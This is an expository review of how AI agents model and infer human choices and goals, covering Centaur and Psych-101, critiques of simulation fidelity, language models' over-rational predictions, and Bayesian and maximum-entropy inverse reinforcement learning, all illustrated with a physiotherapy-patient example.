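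Psych-101 is a dataset of 160 psychological experiments, transcribed by hand, with 60,092 participants and 10,681,650 choices. Each transcript covers one participant's whole session: the instructions, what the participant saw, what they chose and the feedback they got. The experiments include gambling tasks, memory tests, category learning and planning over several steps.

The starting point for training was Llama 3.1 70B, an open language model from Meta with 70 billion parameters. Binz and colleagues left those parameters unchanged and added a small correction to each layer. If $X$ is a layer's input and $W$ its original weights, the output becomes

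$$Y = XW + \alpha X L_1 L_2$$

where $\alpha$ scales the correction and $L_1$ and $L_2$ are thin matrices, the only part that training changes. For a layer with 8,192 inputs and 8,192 outputs, $W$ holds about 67 million numbers. The two thin matrices, which share an inner dimension (or rank) of 8, hold about 131,000 between them. Training scored the model only on the participants' responses, so that it would learn to predict choices and not the wording of instructions. One pass through the data took about five days.

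Binz and colleagues trained on 90% of the participants in each experiment and tested on the rest. They then moved to experiments absent from the training data. One was a two-step planning task with a story about magic carpets, where the training data had only a version with spaceships. Another offered three slot machines, where the training data had tasks with two or with more than three. The last used logical reasoning problems based on a law school admission test, a domain they had deliberately left out. Converting their log-likelihoods into the geometric mean probability that each model gave to people's actual choices produces these figures:

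| Test | Centaur | Llama before fine-tuning | Hand-built model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New participants, familiar experiments | 0.64 | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| New cover story | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| Three slot machines | 0.66 | 0.54 | 0.38 |
| Logical reasoning | 0.19 | 0.15 | none |

With new participants, Centaur beat the specialised hand-built model in all but one experiment. The comparison somewhat favoured Centaur, though, because each hand-built model had one set of parameters for everybody, while Centaur's input included a participant's earlier choices, so its predictions could adjust to that person as the session went on. Researchers normally fit hand-built models to each individual. In the task with three slot machines, the hand-built model used parameters from a task with two and did little better than guessing.

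*Not Even Wrong* (2025) objects that Centaur proposes no mechanisms and therefore models behaviour but not cognition. Oh and Gobet take a similar view of such models, and suggest using them to estimate how much of people's behaviour is predictable. That estimate can help a designer build a simpler model. In one of Binz and colleagues' examples, participants chose between two products, each rated by four experts. DeepSeek-R1, a language model that reasons step by step, generated the hypothesis that people count the positive ratings and use the most reliable expert to break ties. On a score where lower is better, this rule got 181.7 and Centaur, which has 70 billion parameters, got 72.5. Among the choices that only Centaur had predicted, the researchers found people siding with a reliable expert even when the other product had more positive ratings. A weighted average of the two rules scored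 71.7, so a formula that is easy to read did about as well as Centaur.

Oh and Gobet trained fourteen models smaller than Centaur on Psych-101, and one with only 0.6 billion parameters could match their reproduction of Centaur on new participants in familiar experiments. Adding more data of the same kind helped less and less. But on eighteen experiments outside the training set, the larger models were clearly better, and only three of the fourteen beat the best language model that hadn't been trained on human choices. A designer with a new kind of task can't assume that training on other experiments will help.

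### Predicting the next choice and simulating a whole course

In the tests above, the model sees a person's real history and predicts the next choice. An agent planning six weeks of physiotherapy needs something harder. It has to simulate the patient's first evening, add the simulated choice to the history, simulate the second evening from that, and so on. In symbols, with hats for simulated choices and rewards:

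$$\text{prediction: } P(a_t \mid a_{1:t-1}, r_{1:t-1}) \qquad\qquad \text{simulation: } \hat{a}_t \sim P(\cdot \mid \hat{a}_{1:t-1}, \hat{r}_{1:t-1})$$

A model can predict choices well but simulate them badly. Suppose a patient exercises for 15 evenings, has a flare-up and skips the next 15. A model that always gives a 90% chance to repeating yesterday's choice is right on 28 of the 29 evenings after the first, and the geometric mean of the probabilities it gives to the patient's actual choices is 0.83. When the same model simulates 30 evenings, it changes its choice about three times, at random, whether or not there is a flare-up, so it can't help an agent work out whether gentler exercises would have kept the patient going.

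Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025) tested Centaur on both predicting and generating choices in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*. In their reversal-learning task, one of two options is rewarded on 80% of trials and the other on 20%, and these probabilities swap after trial 50. Centaur predicted the next choice better than Llama did. When the models had to generate all 100 choices themselves, Centaur reversed only weakly, while Llama reversed more convincingly. In some runs Centaur stayed with the first option to the end, and in others it switched between the two seemingly at random.

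In this task, Centaur had to match the choices of a simulated prediction-error learner, so the experiment doesn't measure how much Centaur's choices differ from those of real participants. But people do switch within several trials of such a reversal, so a run that never switches is not humanlike.

The other two tasks used human data. In the horizon task, participants make four choices as instructed and then either one or six free ones, and they explore more when they have six. Centaur predicted their choices about as well as a specialised model, but its simulated choices did not show this increase in exploration. In the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, where people must work out a hidden sorting rule and notice when it changes, Centaur made far more errors than people, and the specialised model was better at both prediction and simulation.

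The horizon result conflicts with the original paper. Binz and colleagues had also let Centaur generate its own choices in that task, and reported that it earned an average reward of 54.1, compared with 52.8 for people, and did a similar amount of exploration aimed at uncertain options. Matching the average reward is weak evidence, because a simulation can earn as much as people do while exploring at different times, and because their test counted any difference under 3 points as equivalent when people's standard deviation was 2.9. The two claims about exploration are harder to reconcile, and they rest on different measures, one a fitted exploration parameter and the other the share of good choices at each point in the game. A designer would do best to check simulations on the behaviour the agent will act on, such as how soon patients drop out after a flare-up.

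### What the predictions depend on

Agents intervene by changing what people read, see or earn, so their models of human behaviour have to respond to those changes as people would. *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks* argues that Centaur may mostly continue patterns in a person's earlier choices. Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, tested this on the four tasks where Centaur had done best. They replaced the task instructions with an instruction to always answer "J". A model that followed this instruction would have stopped predicting people's choices, but Centaur still predicted them better than the hand-built models did on all four tasks. When Liu and Ding removed everything except the sequence of choices, Centaur still outperformed the hand-built models on two of the tasks.

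Centaur still did best with the original text, so it was using some of the rest of that text. Oh and Gobet tested which parts matter, using their own smaller models and about thirty experiments. They kept the choices and the sentence layout but replaced what participants saw and the feedback they got with placeholders. This removed 75.7% of what the models had learned and pushed them below chance. The two results are compatible, because someone reading a full record of stimuli, choices and rewards can usually guess the task without the instructions. But they are a problem for any agent that works by changing the instructions, such as one that rewrites a patient's exercise sheet, because a model that makes little use of instructions may fail to predict the effect of the new wording.

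Rewards raise a similar question, and *Better Behavioral Prediction, More Faithful Model Ablations?* examined it with simulated choosers whose decision rule was known. In one task, the choosers picked among four options whose rewards drifted over 200 trials. Even when rewards alone drove their choices, a version of Llama trained without reward information gave those choices a geometric mean probability of 0.62, compared with 0.68 for a version trained with it and 0.25 for guessing. Earlier choices carry information about earlier rewards, since people tend to repeat choices that have been rewarded.

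The study then gave each model a chooser's real choices alongside another chooser's rewards. Under the true decision rule, the probability of the real choices fell from 0.70 to 0.09. Under the Llama model it fell only from 0.68 to 0.56, so the model was much less sensitive to rewards than the choosers were. A simple prediction-error learner predicted the original choices less well, at 0.57, but its probabilities changed in a way closer to the true rule. In a second task, which involved searching a grid for rewards, Llama was better than the simple learner on both counts. So better prediction doesn't reliably bring a more faithful response to rewards, and the ranking of models can change with the task. (The Llama model here was trained in a similar way to Centaur, but on the simulated choosers only.)

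When Centaur came out, Binz told Whalen in *Groundbreaking New AI Trained on Psychology Studies Can Predict Human Behavior* that it "needs to be externally validated by the research community". For *Can AI really simulate human thinking?*, Live Science later asked the Centaur team about a critical study but had received no response when the article was published. The closest thing to a response is a short passage in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026). On new tasks from a larger dataset, Psych-201, Centaur's fit to people's choices improved by 0.28 standard deviations on average. This supports the claim that its training carries over to new tasks, but it doesn't address free simulation.

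### Carrying one person's model to another task

Psych-101 doesn't link the same person across experiments, so Centaur could not learn how someone's behaviour in one task relates to their behaviour in another. This would be useful in a health app, which might use a patient's response to medication reminders to predict their response to exercises.

For *Cross-Centaur*, Asano, Suganuma and colleagues (2026) collected 261,551 decisions from 591 people, each of whom did up to six of twelve tasks. The tasks covered learning from rewards, weighing risks and delays, learning categories, and sharing money with others. The researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter language model on Psych-101 and then on pairs of tasks. For each pair, the model used a person's choices in the first task and a description of the second to predict what that person did in the second.

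To check that the model was using information about the individual, the researchers replaced that person's choices from the first task with someone else's. For choices about risk and delay, the geometric mean probability was 0.45 with the right person's history, 0.42 with someone else's and 0.41 with none. For category learning, the right history made almost no difference. When the researchers left the second task out of the additional training, the results improved on nine of the twelve tasks and got worse on three, mostly by small amounts. The study took participants a median of 36 minutes, so it can't show whether these individual tendencies last for weeks.

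Describing a person to a language model seems to improve its predictions even less than showing it what they did elsewhere. Binz and colleagues (2026) gave models participants' age, gender, nationality, education, diagnoses and questionnaire results where available. This raised or lowered the accuracy of individual predictions by at most 0.02 standard deviations. *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour* (2026) takes a broader approach with Chiron, a model trained to estimate people's scores on psychological scales, predict their individual decisions and simulate groups. One aim is to keep simulated populations from being more uniform than real ones.

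### Language models that expect too much rationality

The easiest way to predict human choices is to ask an ordinary AI assistant what a person would do. Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational Than We Really Are*, using 9,831 pairs of gambles for which they had records of human choices. GPT-4o's predictions had a correlation of 0.94 with a rule that always picks the gamble with the higher expected payoff, while people's choices had a correlation of 0.48 with the same rule.

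GPT-4o's predictions had a correlation of 0.94 with the rule when it reasoned step by step before answering, and 0.28 when it answered immediately. Reasoning also raised their correlation with people's choices from 0.48 to 0.61, so it made the predictions more accurate as well as too rational. Oddly, when the researchers asked GPT-4o to predict the choices of monkeys instead, its predictions were closer to what people chose.

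An over-rational model would predict that the physiotherapy patient exercises almost every evening, so an agent relying on it would have no reason to help a patient who actually exercises on 38% of evenings. The designer may miss this error when reading the simulations, because people also tend to assume that others are rational. When Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o infer people's preferences from their choices, its inferences correlated at 0.97 with those of human participants.

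Evidence from 2026 suggests that newer assistants still differ from people. Binz and colleagues compared base models, which have only learned to predict text, with versions post-trained to be useful assistants. The post-trained models predicted human choices less well in almost every comparison. In the Qwen family, the gap between base models and those trained to follow instructions grew from 0.02 standard deviations in Qwen2 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5, even though the base models were improving. The gap was among the largest in reasoning tasks, possibly because training for correct answers removes human biases the base model had learned. These average effects are small, and the study covered only open models. It also did not repeat the gamble test, so it doesn't update the 0.94. Current assistants are probably still at risk of being too rational, but the size of that risk in the latest models from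 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google needs a direct test. A designer would do better to start from a base model when simulating people.

A language model may match people's average behaviour without matching how their choices change after a loss. Horowitz and Plonsky (2025), in *LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns*, gave people and two smaller language models (GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash) 100 choices between a sure 0 and a gamble that usually paid 1 but lost 10 one time in ten. People took the gamble 71% of the time. The language models took it between 74% and 90% of the time, depending on the model and on how the researchers supplied its earlier choices and payoffs. After a big loss, the language models avoided the gamble on the next trial and then mostly went back to it. People showed the wave that CATIE's designers set out to explain, in which willingness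 to gamble peaked three trials after the loss and then gradually fell. An agent that relied on Gemini to decide when to encourage a patient after a flare-up would get the timing wrong, even with the setup that came within three percentage points of people's average.

### Prompts built on a theory

Designers can also tell a language model how the simulated person thinks. The danger is that they can find a prompt to fit almost any data, even one that fails in new situations. In an example from *General Social Agents* (Manning and Horton, 2026), people asked to share $20 offer between $6 and $9. The prompt "you randomly offer between $6 and $9" may fit these offers perfectly, but it makes no sense when there is only $5 to share. "You are self-interested but fair" could work in both cases. Testing on held-out $20 offers would not reveal this difference, so Manning and Horton tune their prompts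 on one game and test them on another.

The researchers started with a game in which two players each request an amount from 11 to 20, and a player who asks for exactly one less than the other gets a bonus, so 19 beats 20, 18 beats 19, and so on. Their prompts described people who think different numbers of steps ahead, and they chose the mixture that best matched fewer than 200 human responses. On four new games of the same type, this mixture reduced prediction error by 53% to 73% compared with GPT-4o without special instructions. Prompts based on historical figures or personality types sometimes fitted one version of the game but failed on others.

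For a larger test, Manning and Horton generated 883,320 games by varying the rules, drew 1,500 at random and had 4,500 people play them. In the average game, GPT-4o with the tuned prompts assigned 1.54 times as much probability to people's actual choices as it did without them. The ratio was 1.38 compared with the game-theoretic equilibrium and 1.48 compared with a standard mathematical model of limited strategic reasoning.

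Because the games were a random sample, the result applies to all 883,320 games, including those that nobody has played. It doesn't extend to other kinds of decision, or to what people do after practice, since the study measured only their first choices. To get a similar guarantee for physiotherapy, a designer would have to list the combinations of exercises, messages and symptoms that the agent might face, then test the agent's predictions on patients in a random sample of those combinations.

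## Inferring rewards from observed choices

A model can predict whether a patient will exercise tonight without identifying the patient's goal, but an agent built to help needs to estimate both. Designers usually infer the goal by inverting a model that predicts choices from rewards. They give more weight to the candidate reward functions that make the person's observed choices most probable.

### Bayesian inverse planning

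Bayes' rule says how far to shift the weight. If someone makes choices $a_1, \dots, a_n$ in states $s_1, \dots, s_n$, then for each candidate reward function $R$,

$$P(R \mid \text{choices}) \;\propto\; P(R)\,\prod_{t=1}^{n} P(a_t \mid s_t, R)$$

$P(R)$ is the prior, the plausibility of the candidate reward before observing the behaviour. The product is the likelihood, which comes from the forward model, and the result is the posterior. In *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026) use the softmax rule for the likelihood. They define an action's value as its immediate reward plus the discounted rewards of acting optimally from then on. The modelled person can therefore make a mistake now, but plans as if all their later choices will be optimal.

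Suppose the agent knows that the physiotherapy patient has a discount factor of 0.9 and that a session costs effort worth 3. It doesn't know how much the patient values the benefit, which could be 5 or 2, with equal prior probability. The patient then exercises on three evenings out of four. With $\beta = 1$, the likelihood is the chance of exercising, cubed, times the chance of skipping:

| Benefit | Net value of exercising | Chance of exercising | Likelihood | Posterior |
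|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.5 | 0.82 | 0.0997 | 0.91 |
| 2 | −1.2 | 0.23 | 0.0095 | 0.09 |

An agent that keeps the whole posterior predicts exercise tomorrow with probability 0.91 × 0.82 + 0.09 × 0.23 = 0.77. It can also be cautious about what it doesn't know. In one of Bajgar and colleagues' examples, an agent knows the reward of every square in a small grid except one, and sees a single demonstration that would make sense whether or not that square is harmful. If the agent uses the posterior average, it cuts through the unknown square, because that route is worth 8.0 and the way round is worth 5.2. If it subtracts two standard deviations from the average, the short cut is worth 2.7, so it goes round.

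With more than a handful of candidates the computation gets expensive, because the designer has to solve a planning problem for each one to find out what that person would do. Going from action values to rewards is much cheaper. If $Q(s,a)$ is the value of action $a$ in state $s$, then

$$R(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[\max_{a'} Q(s',a')\big]$$

where $s'$ is the next state. Bajgar and colleagues therefore learn a distribution over action values and read the rewards off it. This let them apply Bayesian inference to two Atari games using nothing but the pixels on the screen, which nobody had managed before. Systems already in use, such as route planning in Google Maps, generally return a single best reward function without a posterior.

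### Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning

*Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) presents the best-known method of that kind. The method describes each path through a task by its features, such as miles of motorway or number of left turns, and treats reward as a weighted sum of them, $\theta \cdot f_\zeta$, where $f_\zeta$ lists the features of path $\zeta$ and $\theta$ lists the weights.

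A model whose paths have the same average features as the person's will earn the same reward as the person, whatever the true weights are. However, many different distributions over paths have the right averages. Ziebart and colleagues choose the one with the highest entropy, meaning the one that spreads probability as evenly as the averages allow, so that it expresses no preference the data don't call for. Maximising $-\sum_\zeta P(\zeta)\log P(\zeta)$ with the average features held fixed makes $\log P(\zeta)$ equal to $\theta \cdot f_\zeta$ plus a constant, and hence

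$$P(\zeta) = \frac{\exp(\theta \cdot f_\zeta)}{Z(\theta)}, \qquad Z(\theta) = \sum_{\zeta'} \exp(\theta \cdot f_{\zeta'})$$

The designer finds the weights by maximum likelihood. If $\bar f$ is the average of the features over the person's paths, the log-likelihood per path is $\theta \cdot \bar f - \log Z(\theta)$, and its gradient is

$$\nabla L(\theta) = \bar f - \sum_\zeta P(\zeta)\, f_\zeta$$

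Fitting adjusts the reward weights according to the gap between the average features of the person's observed choices and the averages the model predicts. If drivers cover more motorway miles than the model predicts, the weight on motorways goes up. Fitting stops when the gap is zero.

We can describe the patient's four evenings with one feature, whether the patient exercises, whose observed average is 0.75. With a weight of 0, the model's average is 0.5, which is 0.25 too low, so the weight rises. The averages match when $1/(1+\exp(-\theta)) = 0.75$, which gives a net value of exercising of $\theta = 1.10$. Adding back the effort of 3 and dividing by 0.9 gives a benefit of about 4.6. This method doesn't require a list of candidate values beforehand, but it also doesn't show how reliable an estimate from four evenings is.

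Real tasks have too many paths to add up one by one, so the algorithm works backwards from the end, computing for each state the total of $\exp(\text{reward})$ over all the ways of continuing from there. The probability of an action is its share of that total. A forward pass then uses these probabilities to compute the expected number of visits to each state, which determines the model's average features.

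A model that scores whole paths can predict different choices from one that scores each action separately. Ziebart and colleagues describe three equally good routes from A to B, two of which share their first stretch. A model that scores whole paths gives each route a probability of one third. A model that applies softmax at each junction gives 50% to the route that branches off on its own and 25% to each of the others, and it gives different probabilities for the return trip. Rewards inferred with the second model could therefore reflect the layout of the roads rather than the traveller's preferences.

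The path model and the junction-by-junction model were tested on GPS records from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, covering more than 100,000 miles, with 22 features for road types, speeds, lanes and turns. On 7,403 held-out trips, with the destination known, the path model's most likely route shared 79% of its distance with the driver's. The figure was 77% for the junction-by-junction model and 72% for predicting the fastest route. The fastest-route model had no fitted preferences, so most of the overlap came from knowing the map and the destination.

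The path formula is less suitable when actions have uncertain outcomes. Ziebart and colleagues multiply it by the probabilities of the chance events, an approximation that assumes chance has little effect on behaviour. Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, explains that this makes the modelled person too optimistic, because they value a gamble at the logarithm of the average of $\exp(\text{value})$ rather than at the average value. An even chance of 4 or −4 is then worth 3.3 instead of 0. If a real patient is indifferent between that gamble and an option worth 0, and the agent knows that the bad outcome is worth −4, it will conclude that the good one is worth 0.7 instead of 4. Versions that average over the outcomes before applying the exponential avoid this error.

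### What the inference takes for granted

Both methods explain all of the observed choices with one reward function, so they assume that the person's goals don't change while the agent is observing. That assumption is doubtful for a patient in the first two weeks of treatment, who is still finding out whether the exercises help. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) relaxes it by letting the person act on an estimate of their own rewards. The estimate may be wrong at first, but its total error must grow more slowly than the number of choices, so the average error per choice shrinks over time.

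Multiplying probabilities across evenings also assumes that the noise in each choice is independent. In the example, each evening of exercise favours the larger benefit by 3.5 to 1, and four in a row favour it by about 156 to 1. If the patient decided once, on Monday, and then repeated the choice out of habit, the right figure is still 3.5 to 1. People tend to repeat their choices, so these posteriors are probably too extreme even when they favour the right hypothesis.

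The agent also needs to know what the person thinks their actions lead to, and the usual shortcut is to assume that the person shares the agent's model of the world. A patient who values recovery at 5 but gives the exercises only a 40% chance of working has an expected benefit of 0.4 × 5 = 2, and so behaves exactly like a patient who is sure the exercises work and values recovery at 2. Observing them for more evenings won't distinguish them, and there are proofs that behaviour alone cannot settle many such cases. The first patient needs evidence that physiotherapy works, which would not help the second.

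Finally, the features must include whatever the person cares about. Houlihan, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2023), in *Emotion prediction as computation over a generative theory of mind*, studied a television game in which two players secretly choose to split or steal a pot of money. If both split, each takes half. If only one steals, that player takes everything, and if both steal, neither gets anything. A player who cared only about money would always steal, yet contestants split about half the time. A model whose only feature is money has to treat every split as a mistake. Houlihan and colleagues added preferences for equity and for a good reputation, and their model inferred players' motives much as human observers did. They note that they modelled how observers think about players and didn't test whether the observers were right. Agreement with human intuition is therefore weak evidence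 that an agent has inferred someone's goals correctly.

### When the rationality coefficient is wrong

The calculation for the patient also assumed that $\beta$ was 1. If the designer assumes 3 instead, the same four evenings raise the posterior for a benefit of 5 from 0.91 to 0.998. The patient has done nothing new, but the agent now treats each choice as far more deliberate. Here is the posterior for a benefit of 5 after different weeks:

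| Assumed $\beta$ | Exercised 4 of 4 | Exercised 3 of 4 | Exercised 2 of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.93 | 0.78 | 0.48 |
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.41 |
| 3 | >0.999 | 0.998 | 0.15 |

The last column shows the harm. If the true benefit is 5 and the true $\beta$ is 1, the patient will exercise on exactly two evenings out of four about 13% of the time by chance. An agent with the right $\beta$ then stays close to undecided, while one that assumes 3 is fairly sure that the benefit is 2. The second agent might stop sending messages about the future, since a benefit of 2 is less than the effort of 3 even with no discounting. A single skipped evening counts about 4 to 1 against the larger benefit when $\beta$ is 1, and 89 to 1 when it is 3.

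The error does show up in forecasts. After a patient has exercised on three evenings and skipped one, the agent that assumes $\beta = 3$ still puts the chance of exercise tomorrow at 99%. Comparing such forecasts with what happens is an easy check, and it can suggest a better value of $\beta$. Averaged over the two possible benefits, those four evenings are about ten times as probable with $\beta = 1$ as with $\beta = 3$.

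That comparison works only because the example fixes the benefit at 5 or 2 and the effort at 3. Choices depend only on the product of $\beta$ and the rewards so, as *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (2026) points out, no value of $\beta$ is right or wrong until something else sets the scale of the rewards.

In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2023) set the scale in a calibration phase. They give a person a reward function, ask for feedback as if that function were the person's own, and find the $\beta$ that makes this feedback most likely. They then use that $\beta$ to infer a reward function the agent doesn't know. The task was a grid of coloured tiles with a reward for each colour. The feedback included demonstrations (steering through the grid) and comparisons (saying which of two paths is better).

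With simulated people, a fitted $\beta$ did almost as well as the true one. The common default of 1 did much worse when the simulated person's choices were noisier than that value implies, but setting $\beta$ too low barely hurt the agent's performance. Ghosal and colleagues give a mathematical reason for the asymmetry. If the person never makes mistakes, the true reward function is a best-fitting one at any $\beta$, so setting $\beta$ too low only makes the inference less confident. But when the person makes a mistake, the probability of that choice under the true reward function shrinks exponentially as the assumed $\beta$ grows. Fitting $\beta$ often helped even when the simulated people had systematic biases that the softmax rule can't represent, though it made no difference when they were too optimistic about outcomes.

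The test with real people had only seven participants, who each gave 25 demonstrations and 25 comparisons, spread over five reward functions. The researchers deliberately made the demonstrations hard by running the controls at six steps per second and letting the marker keep sliding if the participant didn't press a key in time. Participants had unlimited time for comparisons. For each reward function, the researchers fitted $\beta$ on the other four and compared inference using that value with inference using the default of 1. According to the appendix of *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, fitting improved inference from demonstrations (p = 0.02) but made no significant difference for comparisons (p = 0.34), which participants answered almost perfectly anyway.

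The improvement was clearest (p = 0.0001) when the agent could choose which kind of feedback to ask for. An agent that overrates people's demonstrations keeps requesting them, even though a simple comparison would give it more information. All of these p-values are probably too low, because the tests treated 35 trials from only seven people as independent.

It is also much easier to tell someone that red tiles are worth 3 points than to specify how much a patient should value a working shoulder. Ghosal and colleagues acknowledge that estimating $\beta$ well without this kind of calibration is an open problem, and they advise erring on the low side when no good estimate is available. Bajgar and colleagues similarly found that in simulated grids, assuming slightly too little rationality was safer than assuming too much. With very little data, a deliberate underestimate even worked better than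 the true value.

A single $\beta$ may be too crude. When people compare pairs of answers from a language model, standard practice uses one value for every judgement. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) proposes varying $\beta$ so that judgements likely to reflect a bias count for less. A physiotherapy agent could similarly give less weight to evenings when the patient reports being exhausted.

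### Learning altruism from an online game

Oliveira, Li and colleagues (2025) asked in *Culturally-attuned AI* whether an agent could learn a group's values by watching its members play a game. They had 300 adults in the US, of whom 190 identified as White and 110 as Latino, play a version of the cooking game Overcooked. Based on earlier research, they expected the Latino participants to share more.

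Each player had 60 seconds to make as many onion soups as possible, at three onions per soup. The participant's onions were close to the stove, while the other player had to walk much further to get theirs. The participant could pass onions across a bridge between the kitchens, but this left less time to make their own soups. The other player, which was really a computer program, signalled for help whenever it walked past the bridge empty-handed.

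In the first round, Latino participants shared 0.24 onions per soup delivered and White participants shared 0.14. The difference is statistically significant, but it amounts to about 0.4 standard deviations, so the two groups overlapped a great deal.

The researchers then cut the first-round recordings into 2,958 short traces, each running from the moment a player picked up an onion to the moment they put it in their own pot or on the bridge. In 476, the onion went to the other player. Oliveira and colleagues used a maximum-entropy method in which a small neural network replaces the weighted sum. The network took 18 numbers as input, describing the state of the game, such as the player's position and whether there was an onion on the bridge. They trained one reward function on each group and, for comparison, one on only the traces where players shared and one on only those where they didn't.

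On a scale where an onion in one's own pot is worth 1, the learned reward for the other player having an onion was 0.27 for the Latino group and 0.08 for the White group. The Latino group also shared more, so the method recovered the difference it was meant to find. The values don't show that one group is more than three times as altruistic, because the relation between a reward and the behaviour it produces isn't linear. The learned values differ by a factor of 3.4, while sharing differs by a factor of 1.7. Each value also comes from a single trained network, with no posterior to show how much it might change with a different sample of players.

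The link to culture is less well supported than the link to behaviour. Women made up 78% of the White group and 52% of the Latino group, and the researchers mention gender and political leaning as other influences on how people played. Participants earned the same pay however many soups they delivered, so generous players lost only points. The researchers also chose the features by hand, including two about giving onions away. Without those two, the method would have attributed sharing to something else, such as a preference for standing near the bridge.

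The later rounds raise a problem for the assumption that goals are stable. In the second round, participants played on the disadvantaged side, and the program helped a random half of them. When they returned to the easier kitchen, those who had been helped shared about twice as much as before, while the others hardly changed. One minute of being helped changed the behaviour that the reward function was supposed to explain. The change might reflect a new attitude to sharing or a new idea of what the game was about, and the researchers can't tell which from onion counts. The group reward functions describe how people played in their first minute, before the second round. The resulting agents shared in new kitchens and donated in an invented money game that the researchers did not test on people.

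### The form of the reward limits what it can show

Even with the right features, the designer has to decide how to combine them. In *Hyperbolic Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rusu, Praturu and colleagues (2026) investigated whether the appeal of being near one exhibit depends on how near the visitor is to another. They used 26 recorded walks through a 13-exhibit ceramics gallery in Los Angeles. Their features were the visitor's distance from each exhibit and position in the room.

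In a weighted sum, each exhibit adds its own amount regardless of the others, so this kind of reward cannot show links between exhibits, whatever the data. The same is true of a reward based on ordinary straight-line distance between the features and a set of fitted values. Rusu and colleagues also measured that distance in a curved (hyperbolic) space, where the effect of one exhibit depends on the others. With this version, they found links between pairs of exhibits, and the links were stronger for pairs that the same visitors tended to approach (a correlation of 0.52, with p = 0.0026 after correcting for the overlap between pairs).

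The fairer comparison is with a neural network, which can represent such links. Its correlation was only 0.21, which was not significant, perhaps because it had 1,601 parameters to fit from 18 walks, while the curved version had 15 parameters. The curved version also predicted visitors' routes best, though on only four test walks. A designer who had fitted only the weighted sum would have got 13 exhibit weights and no sign that visitors were choosing exhibits in combination.

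## Telling goals apart from mistakes

An agent that sees the physiotherapy patient exercise on 38% of evenings could explain this by what the patient wants, how much weight they give to the future, or what they think the exercises do. With the effort at 3 and $\beta = 1$, three different patients would exercise this often. The impatient patient values the benefit at 5 but has a discount factor of 0.5. The patient with little to gain has a discount factor of 0.9 but values the benefit at only 2.78. The misinformed patient has a discount factor of 0.9 and values the benefit at 5, but believes the exercises have only a 56% chance of working. All three expect a discounted benefit of 2.5 from tonight's session, 0.5 less than the effort.

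More evenings of the same kind can't separate these patients, but a change in their circumstances can. Suppose a new set of exercises brings the same benefit in half the time. Half a step of delay multiplies a reward by $\sqrt{\gamma}$, which is 0.71 for the impatient patient and 0.95 for the other two. Alternatively, a physiotherapist could convince the patient that the exercises work. The chances of exercising would then be:

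| Patient | Now | Benefit in half the time | Convinced that exercises work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impatient | 0.38 | 0.63 | 0.38 |
| Little to gain | 0.38 | 0.41 | 0.38 |
| Misinformed | 0.38 | 0.41 | 0.82 |

Thirty evenings with the faster exercises would typically shift the odds for or against impatience by a factor of about 20.

These tests work because the agent already knows that the shorter delay affects only the discounting, that the patient believes the physiotherapist, and that people tend to choose what they value more. If it didn't know the last of these, the data would also fit a fourth patient, who enjoys the exercises (+3), dreads the recovery (−5), has a discount factor of 0.5 and tends to pick whichever option they value less ($\beta = -1$). This patient's chances of exercising are 0.38, 0.63 and 0.38, the same as the impatient patient's. The two patients would also match in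 any other test, so the agent could not rule out this absurd explanation by observing the patient's choices.

### Why behaviour alone can't settle it

Mindermann and Armstrong (2018), in *Occam’s razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, turn this problem into a general argument. They assume the agent knows what the person would do in every state, which is the most that observation could reveal. The agent then has to split this policy $\pi$ into a planner $p$ and a reward function $R$ such that $p(R) = \pi$. The planner can be any rule, however foolish.

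Every reward function $R$ passes this test, because there is a planner that ignores $R$ and returns $\pi$. The observed behaviour therefore rules out some pairs of planner and reward, but it doesn't rule out any reward by itself.

An earlier version of the argument, *Impossibility of deducing preferences and rationality from human policy* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2018), proves that an agent acting on the wrong reward can do very badly. Take the reward function $R$ with the largest gap $G$ between the best and worst totals that any policy could earn. Whatever the agent does, its total under $R$ is in either the lower or the upper half of that range. If it is in the lower half, the agent falls at least $G/2$ short of the best possible total when the person's reward function is $R$. If it is in the upper half, the agent falls at least $G/2$ short when the reward function is $-R$. Since the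 person's behaviour is compatible with both reward functions, observing it does not improve the worst case.

Researchers often get round results of this kind by preferring simple hypotheses. Mindermann and Armstrong measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that produces a hypothesis (its Kolmogorov complexity). Any pair that reproduces the policy has to contain the information in the policy, so it can't be much simpler than the policy itself. Three useless pairs come very close to that limit:

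| Planner | Reward function | What it implies about the patient |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores rewards and returns the observed policy | 0 for everything | Wants nothing |
| Takes the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever the person does, 0 for anything else | Wants exactly what they do and never makes a mistake |
| Takes the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever the person does, 0 for anything else | Dislikes everything they do |

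Each of them needs only a few lines of code on top of the policy, so a preference for simplicity favours them, or at least gives no reason to reject them.

Even an agent that found the correct pair of planner and reward function could not be sure it was correct. For any planner $p$, let $-p$ be the planner that responds to a reward function as $p$ would respond to its negative. Then $-p(-R) = p(R) = \pi$, so the reversed pair makes the same predictions. It adds only two minus signs, so the agent can't use simplicity to distinguish a person's goals from their exact opposite.

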